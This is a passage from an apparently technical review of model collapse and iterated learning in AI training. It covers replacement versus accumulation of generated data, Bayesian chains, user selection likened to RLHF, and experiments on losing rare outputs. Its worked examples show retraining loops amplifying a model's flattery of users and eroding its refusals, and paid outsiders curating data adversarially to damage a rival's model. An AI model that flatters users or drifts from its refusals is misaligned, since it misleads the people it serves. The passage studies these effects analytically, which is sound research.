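Schaeffer and colleagues argue that confusion over definitions has made collapse seem more threatening than the evidence warrants. Their example is an image generator that Alemohammad and colleagues trained on an accumulating set of faces. A standard measure of image error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Both groups who cited this graph read it correctly, but Alemohammad and colleagues counted the result as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took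 it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

Their stronger argument is that forecasts of useless future models mostly come from studies that assume replacement, while in practice developers use more data each time. Meta trained its first three generations of Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. Developers have also become better at filtering web text, and the leading ones already hold large collections from before generated text was common. Even under replacement, total collapse takes longer with more data. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the first signs of collapse.

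They conclude that average error on real data will neither rise catastrophically nor grow without limit. They do expect models to lose rare data and some distinct types of data, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They also think scaling laws may change.

The prediction about average error is well supported for pretraining but less informative about fine-tuning, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that other settings may need other assumptions. Their standard of realism is reasonable, but it favours their own experiments, since several of them also worked on the papers that introduced accumulation.

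The estimate of trillions of models is for the time until only one outcome is left. Rare outcomes tend to disappear much sooner. Under replacement, a word that occurs ten times in the original data tends to disappear after about ten rounds, even if the rest of the dataset is enormous.

### What a bounded average leaves out

Linear regression is a poor test of what happens to rare cases. Each generated delivery time gets noise with the full variance $\sigma^2$, which is fixed rather than estimated, so the spread can't shrink even under replacement. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this example against their eight definitions and found no loss of variance or tails in either regime. As far as they know, nobody has worked out how the choice of data regime affects any kind of collapse other than rising average error.

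The model that copies frequencies does have a tail. Suppose a developer starts with 100 real replies, one of which flatters the user, and adds 100 generated replies each round. The $n$-th batch makes up $1/n$ of the pool when it is added, so expected variety falls by a fraction $1/(100n^2)$, compared with 1% if each batch replaced the previous one. The total loss over infinitely many rounds is less than 2%, whereas replacement would halve expected variety in 69 rounds. The real flattering reply also stays in the pool, so no later model gives flattery a probability of zero.

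This protection works only if models generate rare behaviour as often as they have learned to. Suppose the sampling settings reduce a rare behaviour to 60% of its learned rate in each batch, roughly what a temperature of 0.9 does to a behaviour with a probability of 1%. Adding the $n$-th batch then multiplies the rate in the pool by $1-0.4/n$. The tenth model shows the behaviour at 44% of the original rate and the hundredth at 18%, and the rate keeps falling towards zero. This loss is still much slower than under replacement, where the tenth model would show the behaviour at 1% of the original rate.

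If the models never generate the behaviour, its share of the pool falls as fast as the share of real data. By the tenth model, the shop's twelve refusals would be among 120,000 letters. A model might still learn from twelve examples, but if it didn't, the average error would barely rise. Glasses are missing from Gerstgrasser and colleagues' generated faces, which suggests that this kind of loss can happen in practice.

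The bound also fails when every round pushes the model in the same direction. Suppose every model flatters one percentage point more often than the data it learned from. Under replacement, the tenth model flatters nine points more often than the first. Under accumulation, the push in round $n$ has a weight of $1/n$, so the difference is $\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{10}$, or about 1.9 points. By the hundredth model it is about 4.2 points, and it keeps growing until the rate can't rise any further. Random errors partly cancel, so their total squared error grows as the sum of $1/n^2$, which is finite, while repeated pushes add up as the sum of $1/n$, which has no limit.

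The amount of generated data matters here too. If each model doubled the pool instead of adding a batch of constant size, every push would have a weight of one half and flattery would rise by half a point each round. The factor of $\pi^2/6$ is therefore good evidence that accumulation restrains neutral drift, but it doesn't show that accumulation would stop a consistent bias from changing a model's values.

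### Adding real data in every round

Bertrand and colleagues studied a developer who trains each model on the original real data plus only the latest model's output. Training stays stable if the proportion of generated data is small enough, according to He and colleagues' summary of the result. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the proof requires a good first model and continued training, which they consider far from current practice for frontier models. They also stress that the limit on generated data is sufficient but not necessary, because accumulating data can keep the error bounded even as the share of real data falls towards zero.

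He and colleagues consider a developer who must delete old customer data, perhaps for privacy reasons, but collects $n$ new real examples each round. The developer combines them with $m$ examples from the previous model and gives the real data a total weight of $w$. To estimate an average, the new error combines $w$ times the error in the fresh data with $1-w$ times the error in the generated data, which includes whatever error the previous model had. If $V$ is the expected squared error after many rounds and the variance of one example is 1, then

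$$V=\frac{w^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\left(V+\frac1m\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac1n\cdot\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2\,n/m}{2w-w^2}.$$

With equal amounts of real and generated data, the best weight on the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error is then about 62% of the error from using the latest real batch alone. Generated data help here because the previous model learned from earlier real batches that the developer no longer has, and its output preserves some of that information, though less than the original records would.

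Pooling the two datasets gives the real data a weight of $n/(n+m)$, which is never the best choice. The difference is small with equal amounts of real and generated data, where pooling gives an error of 67% and the best weight gives 62%. With ten times as much generated data as real, the errors are 52% and 27% respectively. To use the best weight, the developer must be able to tell real data from generated data, for example through watermarks or detection tools.

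Putting too little weight on real data is much worse than putting too much. With equal amounts of real and generated data, a weight below one third on the real data makes the estimate less accurate than using the latest real batch alone. At a weight of 1%, the error is about 49 times as large as with that batch alone. Estimates of spread are even more sensitive to low weights. For a bell curve with 100 generated examples per round, He and colleagues' formula gives an infinite expected error if the weight on real data is about 1% or less.

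He et al. prove that, with large samples, the same weight is also best for a broad class of regression models and for some methods that assume no particular distribution. But in their setting, sampling noise is the only flaw in the generated data. If the previous model had a persistent bias, its output would pass on that bias along with the useful information.

### Networks of models

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extend the theory to many models that train on one another's output. They draw each model or source of real data as a point, with an arrow from A to B if B trains on data from A. A point with no incoming arrows, such as a source of real data or a model that its developer no longer updates, is stable because it never changes.

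Suppose model A trains on clerks' letters and the output of an old, unchanging model, while model B trains only on A's output. Model C trains only on its own output, and model D trains on clerks' letters and C's output. Wu and colleagues' condition implies that A and B avoid collapse, but C and D collapse. B avoids it without training on real data directly because A's output continually carries information from stable sources. D collapses even though it trains on real letters every round, because C's errors grow without limit and D takes in a fixed share of them. In the earlier formula, $p$ stays the same but $c^2$ keeps rising.

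In general, a model collapses if it receives information, directly or through other models, from a model that gets none from a stable source, even indirectly. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, with large samples, for a wider class of methods. They define collapse as an error much larger than training on the same amount of real data would produce.

The condition depends only on which arrows exist, so it can't show how accurate the models will be. He and colleagues' example with a weight of 1% has a source of fresh real data, and its error is bounded but still 49 times that of a single real batch. How much fresh real data flows in may matter as much to a developer as whether any does.

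Training on another company's output can even be better than training on one's own. In the delivery example, the second model under accumulation has an error of $1.25E_1$, because its generated data repeat the error already present in the real data. If the generated half came from a competitor's model that had learned from 1,011 different orders, the two errors would be independent and the second model's error would be about $0.75E_1$. Vu and colleagues studied regression models that all learn from one another and found that this interaction could improve performance, but also made the models more alike.

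Wu and colleagues assume that all the models are trying to learn the same distribution. That is reasonable for delivery times but less so for values. If two companies want their assistants to refuse different requests, each company's output has a lasting flaw by the other's standards. This flaw acts like a fixed $c^2$, so neither company could remove its effect just by adding more data in the same proportions.

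## Theory: what gives the change a direction

Neutral drift has no preferred direction. For a disposition to move the same way round after round, something must push it steadily, such as the learner's bias or selection.

### What a chain of learners converges to

A model that copies frequencies has no expectations, but most learners have some. If a new clerk sees a colleague flatter nine customers out of ten, she will probably guess that the colleague's usual rate is lower, since few people flatter that much. Bayesian statistics represents such expectations as a prior, which gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $P(h)$ before the learner sees any data $d$. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probability of $h$ after the learner has seen the data:

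$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}.$$

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes iterated learning in a chain of Bayesian learners that share one prior. Each learner sees data from the previous one, draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, and generates data for the next. As the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

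The core of the proof takes two lines. Suppose a learner holds each hypothesis with exactly its prior probability. The data it generates then have the probability $P(d)=\sum_h P(d\mid h)P(h)$, and the next learner holds $h$ with probability

$$\sum_d P(h\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid h)\,P(h)=P(h).$$

A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. It also gets there from any starting point, by a standard theorem about Markov chains (sequences in which each state depends only on the one before), as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't simply cycle. Frequency copiers fail the first condition, because a model that never flatters can't lead to one that does. Griffiths and Kalish explain the result by noting that the original data are a single piece of information, while the prior affects every learner in the chain.

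Suppose the learners' prior for the rate of flattery is a Beta(1,3) distribution. Its mean is 0.25, and it carries as much weight as four earlier replies, one of them flattering. A learner that sees 96 replies, $X$ of them flattering, then has an expected rate of $(1+X)/100$. If the previous rate was $p$, the next one is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[p']=\frac{1+96p}{100}=0.25+0.96\,(p-0.25).$$

The expected rate's distance from 0.25 shrinks by 4% a round. Starting from 0.9, the rate is expected to get halfway to 0.25 in about 17 rounds, even though nobody has selected against flattery and every dataset is a fair sample. More data slows the chain down but doesn't change where it ends up. With 9,996 replies a round, getting halfway would take about 1,700 rounds.

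The 0.25 is an average over many chains. Each chain's rate keeps fluctuating, and at any given time late in the process, about one chain in eight has a rate above one half.

A developer can stop the pull towards the prior by using more data in each round than in the last. Chazelle and Wang (2016) prove in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that, for any discrete class of languages, a slight, steady increase in the length of training is enough to keep a chain from losing what it was first taught. In the flattery example, each round with $n$ replies multiplies the distance from 0.25 by $n/(n+4)$. The product of these factors stays above zero if the datasets grow slightly faster than linearly with the round number. Xu and colleagues found the same threshold for sampling error.

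Accumulating data also limits the drift. If the developer starts with 96 real replies and adds 96 generated ones each round, the expected rate of flattery in the pool falls from 90% to about 87% and levels off. The prior still counts for only four replies when the pool holds thousands, so its effect weakens as the pool grows, unlike that of a constant push of one percentage point per model.

### Learners that pick the likeliest hypothesis

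Convergence to the prior depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners that always pick the one with the highest posterior probability. For these learners, the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information each learner passes on.

A small example, adapted from their case of two languages, shows how large the difference can be. Each model in a chain sees one letter with its reply and must infer whether the shop's policy is to decline heater requests or to explain how to disable the cut-out. The prior probability of declining is 60%. Replies follow the policy 95% of the time, and half the letters are about refunds, which provide no evidence about the heater policy.

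If the models sample from their posteriors, 60% of them decline in the long run. If they pick the likeliest policy instead, a refund letter always leads to declining, because the prior favors declining 60% to 40%, but a heater letter outweighs the prior. An explaining model follows a declining one 2.5% of the time, and a declining model follows an explaining one 52.5% of the time, so about 95% of the models decline in the long run. A prior of 51% would give the same result. If all the letters were about heaters, the prior would have no influence and half the models would decline. If replies followed the policy only 55% of the time, no single letter could outweigh the prior, and every model would decline.

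Ordinary training searches for one set of weights that fits the data well, so it is probably closer to picking the likeliest hypothesis than to sampling one. A slight initial leaning could therefore become a near-universal behaviour, especially where the training data contain little evidence about that behaviour.

### What serves as a language model's prior

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies iterated learning to language models that learn from their own output. The theory predicts that a bias in the models' prior, useful or harmful, will grow if the loop runs too long. It assumes that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt with no change to its weights, approximates Bayesian inference. Experiments with several models supported the predictions, but the experiments also used in-context learning, so they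 are weaker evidence about retraining.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the test to fine-tuning. It replaces the general prior with specific tendencies of language models, such as favouring frequent forms and simple patterns. Each generation passes on 50,000 passages, far more than people receive in typical laboratory versions of the experiment. According to the paper, this should slow the growth of biases but not prevent it. None of these tendencies is a value, but a bias towards simplicity might gradually remove the exceptions from a rule, leaving a simpler one such as "always decline".

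The theorem also lets researchers use a chain to find out what a model's prior is. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random from the years up to the predicted death and asked again, running 100 chains of twelve rounds each. The resulting distributions looked much like those other researchers had obtained from people.

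Zhu and Griffiths also showed GPT-4 ten coin flips, asked for the probability of heads, and used the answer to generate the next ten. The estimates moved towards 0 and 1, which they interpret as reflecting the model's prior. But a learner that only reported the observed frequency would lose about 72% of its expected variety in twelve rounds of ten flips, so its estimates would also move towards the extremes. The coin result therefore can't distinguish a preference for extremes from random drift.

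Griffiths and Kalish's theorem requires every learner to have the same prior. This condition fits training that restarts from the original weights each round. The chain then moves towards whatever those weights make easy to learn, so a trait that the original model lacked would probably fade. If each round instead continues training the previous round's model, the prior changes along with the model, and the theorem gives no fixed endpoint. A trait may then persist simply because every round starts from a model that already has it.

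### Selection by users

Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The dataset JourneyDB contains only these enlarged images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models what happens when developers train each generation of a model on images chosen this way.

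In their model, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{r(x_j)}},$$

where the reward $r(x)$ measures how much users like $x$. The next model learns the distribution of the chosen outputs perfectly. When $K$ is very large, this gives

$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Each round thus multiplies the probability of an output by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales the total to one.

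Suppose 1% of replies flatter, and flattering replies have a reward advantage of 0.5. In a direct comparison, users would then choose the flattering reply about 62% of the time. With a very large choice, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ each round. After ten rounds they are $e^5\approx148$ times as high, which takes the share of flattering replies from 1% to 60%. A smaller choice slows this down:

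| Rounds | Choice of two | Choice of four | Very large choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 5.5% | 11% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 26% | 60% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under neutral drift, flattery that starts at 1% has a 99% chance of disappearing. Here, a mild preference for it makes it universal unless sampling error eliminates it in the first few rounds. Ferbach and colleagues exclude that risk by assuming that each model learns the exact distribution.

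They prove that the average of $e^r$ rises until every output has the highest reward available at the start. For a very large choice, the reason is visible in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^r]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]}.$$

Average reward rises each round in proportion to the variance in reward, so it keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward. Since the average can't exceed the maximum, the gains must shrink toward zero, and so must the variance.

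The variance of the reward vanishes, but outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another. If users cared only about flattery, for example, the replies would all flatter but could still differ in length or vocabulary. In practice, people have preferences about most features of a text, so there may be few exact ties.

The process closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train a language model to score highly on it. A penalty keeps the result close to the initial model $p_0$. The aim is to maximise

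$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far $p$ is from $p_0$. The solution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. After $t$ rounds of selection with a very large choice, the model is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, so, as Ferbach and colleagues point out, $t$ rounds are equivalent to RLHF with $\beta=1/t$.

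In the retraining loop, the effective $\beta$ falls every round without anyone deciding to lower it, whereas a developer who uses RLHF sets $\beta$ deliberately. The developer of a retrained model may not know the reward, because the training data contain only the outputs that users chose. If those users have a bias, the loop amplifies it. When Ferbach and colleagues selected generated pictures by an image classifier's confidence, biases emerged in the later models.

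### How far reference data can hold selection back

Now suppose that half of each round's data come from a fixed reference, such as the original real data, in which 1% of replies flatter. If $s$ is the current share of flattery, the next share is

$$s'=\tfrac12\cdot0.01+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{s\,e^{0.5}}{1+s\,(e^{0.5}-1)}.$$

It reaches about 2.5% after ten rounds and settles near 2.6%, instead of passing 60% and continuing toward 100%. Reference data limit the shift but don't undo it. Ferbach and colleagues prove this more generally. If outputs differ in reward, the average of $e^r$ in every later round is higher than in the reference. The real distribution can be a fixed point of the loop only if users don't select some outputs over others.

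The protection depends heavily on the strength of selection. While flattery is rare, each round multiplies it by roughly the share of generated data times $e^r$. In the example this is $0.5\times1.65\approx0.82$, so flattery would die out if the reference didn't keep supplying it. If the product is above 1, selection increases flattery faster than the reference data dilutes it. With a reward advantage of 1, meaning users choose flattery 73% of the time in a direct comparison, flattery's share settles at about 23%. With the original advantage of 0.5 but only a tenth of the data from the reference, it settles at about 75%. A developer who knows only that training includes real data can't tell whether the shift will be small or large.

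The reference also pulls the model only towards the values it contains. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse 95% of harmful requests and then mixes in web text whose writers refuse half of them. Even with no selection, if half of each round's data come from that text, the gap between the model's refusal rate and 50% halves every round. After three rounds, the model refuses about 56% of harmful requests. To protect refusals, the reference must include them at the rate the developer wants, and human-written text doesn't necessarily do so.

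### Choosers who disagree or change

Real users don't share one reward function, and some may want to damage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad choices on a competitor's platform. If these people account for a share $\phi$ of the choices and follow a reward $\tilde r$, then with a very large choice

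$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r]=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r]+(1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^r]}{\mathbb{E}[e^r]}+\phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^r,e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

If the outsiders' rewards are positively correlated with ordinary users' rewards, those users still get more of what they like each round, so careless or noisy choices may do little harm. Wei and Zhang find that if the correlation is negative, convergence to the maximum reward is no longer guaranteed.

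The share of hostile outsiders needed to change the outcome depends on the case. Suppose ordinary users give flattery an advantage of 0.5 and the outsiders give it a disadvantage of 0.5. Flattery still takes over if outsiders make less than about 38% of the choices, and it disappears if they make more than about 62%. Between those shares, it settles at an intermediate rate. The formula doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so a developer's own reviewers could have the same effect by marking down flattering replies.

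Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence, because their lower bound on reward drops below the real data's average when the correlation is negative. Reward is then no longer guaranteed to stay at or above that average, but this doesn't prove that it falls below it.

Users' preferences may also change in response to the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions. In their theory, users choose as in Ferbach and colleagues' theory, and after each round the users' preferences move part of the way towards the new model's average output.

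Imagine that replies are either warm or blunt and that users have no initial preference. By chance, 55% of replies are warm. Users get used to warmth and choose it slightly more often, which makes the next model warmer. If users' preferences move halfway towards the model's average each round and users choose from many replies, about 95% of replies are warm after ten rounds. If the model had started with 45% warm replies, only about 5% would be warm by then.

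Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. They show that when training uses only selected outputs, any single output can be an end state, in which the model produces only that output and users prefer it. Their convergence proof covers starting points already close to such a state, but in the example with two kinds of reply, any initial lead is enough to reach one.

Lock-in makes it harder to tell drift from a push by repeating runs. Selection sends most runs the same way when preferences are fixed, but if preferences follow the model, sampling error may determine which disposition gets ahead, and selection then drives different runs to opposite extremes. A researcher who saw the runs diverge could easily mistake strong selection for neutral drift.

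Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the loop approaches the same end state from any starting point. The proof relies on a very cautious bound. For users as choosy as those in the example, the bound would guarantee a single end state only if generated data made up less than 1% of each round. In the example, where the reference is split evenly between warm and blunt replies, any share of generated data below two thirds is enough. The end state is then an even split too, so the choice of reference decides the outcome. Wei and colleagues propose a method for choosing the reference and its share together.

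### Verification as selection

A developer can also let a program check each output and train only on those that pass. A checker that accepts 90% of correct replies and 30% of wrong ones triples the odds that a reply is correct in each round, which corresponds to a reward advantage of $\ln 3\approx1.1$. A model that gives the right refund deadline 60% of the time would be right 93% of the time after two rounds. The frequency of an error that the checker can't detect drifts without this correction, and an error becomes more common if the checker accepts it more often than the right answer.

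Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studies both forces in a simple model of public text. Programs learn short-range word statistics from a shared collection and publish new texts to it, and later programs learn from the result. Without a filter, rare forms are subject only to neutral drift. Replacing only part of the collection each round slows the drift. When a tenth is replaced, the variance added per round is a hundredth of what full replacement would add.

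The effect of a filter depends on what it favours. Suppose good letters from the shop open with an order number and repeat it at the end. A program that considers only the last few words can't make the numbers match. Riis proves that if programs simply publish what they generate, the collection can settle only in states where such long-range patterns add nothing to the short-range statistics. This holds even if the programs look several words ahead as they write. Long-range structure can persist if the standard for publication favours a quality that short-range statistics can't produce, such as matching numbers. In an exact calculation over 40 generations, this structure fell almost to zero without such a standard and stabilised well above zero with one.

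Selection can therefore preserve something that drift would destroy, but it has drawbacks. Riis also ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, with a filter that rejected words likely to lead to a dead end. With the filter, the programs could rely on their full short-range memory for longer, but their text became more repetitive. Filters that let through only finished work also remove failed attempts, from which later models might have learned how to debug a program or search for a proof.

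These programs are far simpler than modern language models, and Riis presents them as an exactly solvable case rather than a description of real models. The distinction between kinds of filter probably applies to real models too. For code and formal proofs, a checker can test for success directly. For open-ended prose, Riis warns that a filter may just reinforce what editors or the public already favour. Most values have the same problem, because no test like running a program can establish whether the shop should have declined a request. A model that judges refusals applies its own standard, and repeated training pushes later models towards that standard, including its mistakes.

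### Whether behavioural drift is unavoidable

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that AI systems will move away from human behaviour as developers use more synthetic data, and calls this drift "unavoidable" unless the synthetic data mimic human data perfectly. In his formal example, a share $\alpha_t$ of the training data comes from people and the rest from the latest model, and he assumes that $\alpha_t$ falls over time. A central hypothesis, which he doesn't prove, is that the divergence then grows, except in models with a strong anchor of human data.

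Whether the divergence grows depends as much on what happens to the old synthetic data as on the share of human data. Suppose the human share is $1/t$ in round $t$. If all the other data come from the newest model, in samples of constant size, the sampling error in an estimated average grows without limit, about a third as fast as under replacement. But if the developer keeps every earlier batch, the human share can fall just as quickly while the accumulation bound still holds.

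A learner's bias may even reduce the divergence from human behaviour. If a chain starts with unusual behaviour and the models' prior resembles human behaviour, each round brings the models closer to human behaviour on average. Selection can also reduce or increase the divergence, and having humans choose does not guarantee human-like output. People may prefer more flattery than they would write themselves. If so, the loop produces a model that flatters more than people do, even when humans make every choice.

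Campedelli's weaker claim, that models trained on synthetic data won't match human behaviour exactly, is better supported. Some bias or selection is nearly always present, and in the example with half reference data it keeps flattery permanently above its original rate, though the difference levels off at 1.6 percentage points. Campedelli also argues that when models in a network can all influence one another, drift in one can spread to the rest. But in Wu and colleagues' theory, the same connections also carry information from real data to models that never train on it directly.

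## Experiments on the quality and variety of output

The theorems describe simple learners, such as models that copy frequencies or fit straight lines. Neural networks generalise, train imperfectly and generate text under settings developers choose, so researchers need experiments to find out how quickly these networks lose quality or variety and what they lose first.

### The founding experiments

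Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 dataset. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the training text, and the next generation trained on those continuations. The main measure was perplexity on real test text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance deteriorated only slightly.

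The two runs differ in training length as well as in the real data, since the models trained for five passes through the data in the first run and ten in the second. The continuations also came from beam search, which favors highly probable text and so cuts off the tail of the distribution by design. As a result, the experiment can't separate the effect of finite samples from the effect of beam search.

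In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, the ninth-generation model, given a passage about medieval church building, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers scored each generation's output with the first model, most of the text had become more probable than before, but some had become so improbable that the first model would hardly ever have written it. The later models had lost rare text and added mistakes of their own. Many also repeated phrases. When the researchers penalised repetition, the next models were worse, with about twice the original perplexity.

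Alemohammad and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, ran the equivalent experiment on images and varied the supply of real data. When only the first generation was trained on real images, the generated faces became worse and less varied, and faint artefacts grew into visible patterns. Keeping the original faces in the training set slowed this decline. This is the run in which the error doubled and then levelled off. Adding new real images in every generation prevented the decline if there were enough of them relative to the generated ones.

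The experiments measured quality and variety separately. Many image generators have a setting that makes pictures more typical and usually better looking. With this setting on, quality held up over successive generations of training, but variety fell faster than with it off, so a developer who looked at only a few samples might not have noticed the loss.

### Replacement and accumulation side by side

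Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model wrote a new dataset as large as the original. The next model, starting from new weights, trained either on that dataset alone (replacement) or on all the data so far (accumulation). With replacement, the loss on held-out stories rose over the generations, and by the eighth the largest model was using invented words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. These results held at every model size and at sampling temperatures of both 0.3 and 1, though with replacement the loss rose faster at the lower temperature.

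Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested replacing the old data with a larger dataset each generation, the third case in their regression analysis. The loss still rose, but more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the old data did not come only from more training.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment at a kindergarten reading level. The comparison between regimes is still valid, but such stories have a much shorter tail than human writing, so there was little in the tail for accumulation to preserve.

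The same comparison gave less uniform results outside language. With a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules, replacement did nearly all its damage in the first round of generated data, while accumulation kept the loss roughly constant. With a model that generates faces, replacement eventually produced more or less the same face every time. Accumulation slowed the rise in error without stopping it, and glasses disappeared from the generated faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention that Martínez and colleagues had seen rapid deterioration under accumulation, with a different kind of network and far fewer images, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The proof that accumulation bounds the error is for linear regression, and the result evidently doesn't carry over to every network.

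Kazdan and colleagues extended the comparison to fine-tuning, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and HelpSteer2, a dataset of prompts and replies. Over ten generations, loss on real replies rose under replacement and stayed bounded under accumulation at all three sizes. They found the same contrast when they repeatedly fitted bell curves. With 100 samples per round, their formula for accumulation gives a final expected variance of about 98% of the original, whereas under replacement the variance vanishes in nearly every run.

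Their third regime, fixed-budget accumulation, fell between the other two in all five settings they tried, including pretraining on TinyStories. They describe the result both as slow, gradual degradation and as a loss that typically reaches a plateau. The difference matters in the long run, because an error that keeps rising slowly eventually becomes as bad as one that rises fast. The error does level off for a simple average, at just under three times its original value, but about ten generations of a language model are too few to tell a plateau from a slow climb.

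Kazdan and colleagues also asked when adding generated data helps. A small amount lowered the loss on real test data when real data were scarce, but any amount raised it when real data were plentiful. One of their examples, kernel density estimation, suggests why. This method places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds the bumps up. With few points there are gaps between the bumps, and generated points fill some of them. The estimate becomes smoother, which helps when the true distribution is smooth, even though the generated points contain no new information about it.

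### What an average can hide

Would the loss in these experiments have risen noticeably if a model had forgotten something rare? Test loss is the average of $-\ln q$ over real text, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If a share $\epsilon$ of the test tokens belongs to some rare kind of text, and the model's probabilities there become $k$ times smaller, the loss rises by

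$$\Delta L=\epsilon\,\ln k.$$

The shop's letters about the heater make up 0.1% of the total. If the model gives every token in the replies a tenth of its former probability, the loss rises by about 0.0023, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.02. If the probabilities fall to a millionth of their former values, the loss rises by only 0.014. Raising the probabilities of all the other tokens by a quarter of a percent would cancel the first increase, so the test loss can fall even while the model loses the ability to answer letters about the heater.

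Test loss at least includes rare text, but scores for generated text can miss its disappearance entirely, because a judge rates only what the model writes.

Counting categories can also miss changes within a category. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) describes image models trained on a mixture of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rare category. In one setting, bags made up 20% of the real images, and each generation trained on 72 new real images and 56 from the previous model. To imitate a developer's imperfect handling of generated data, the experimenters added noise to the previous model's internal codes before it turned them into pictures. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags. But typical bags, meaning those the classifier scored at least as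 highly as the median real bag, had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without the noise.

The noise blurred some T-shirts so that the classifier labeled them as bags, and it made actual bags look less like bags. The count of bags rose while recognizable bags, which a developer would want to preserve, were disappearing. Something similar could happen with refusals if the count included replies that open with an apology and then answer the question anyway.

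Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to predict such losses without running the whole loop hundreds of times. From how often a model generates typical bags, they calculated the probability of each possible number of them in the next training set. They then trained many networks once each to measure how a network responds to a training set with a given number of typical bags. Applying these two results in turn six times gave the probability that typical bags would end up below half their original share. For the setting above, they predicted 34.6%, and 35.4% of the actual chains ended that way. Without noise, the figures were 10.9% and 8.9%.

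On two-dimensional toy data, the forecasts for nine of ten kinds of model were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. They were off by 16 points for the tenth, an image-generation method whose errors built up over the rounds in a way that couldn't be detected from any single round. This seriously limits how well the first round can be used to predict the outcome of a long loop. The method also forecasts only what happens to one rare group that the researcher has picked beforehand. It can't search a language model for the groups that are about to vanish, which would be more useful.

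Variance can also be misleading. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, on up to 32,768 small photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained each later generation from new weights, using only the previous generation's images. The first models generated new images, but after several rounds the models could only copy images from their training sets. They measured this by the distance between each generated image and the nearest training image, which fell almost exponentially from round to round, and faster for smaller datasets.

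Over the same rounds, the images gathered into many tight clusters, but the clusters remained spread over about the same range, so overall variance was a poor guide to the change. An entropy estimate based on the distance from each training image to its nearest neighbour was a better guide. It had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance from generated images to training images. Some of that correlation probably comes from the setup itself, because both measures use nearest-neighbour distances and each model's output becomes the next model's training set.

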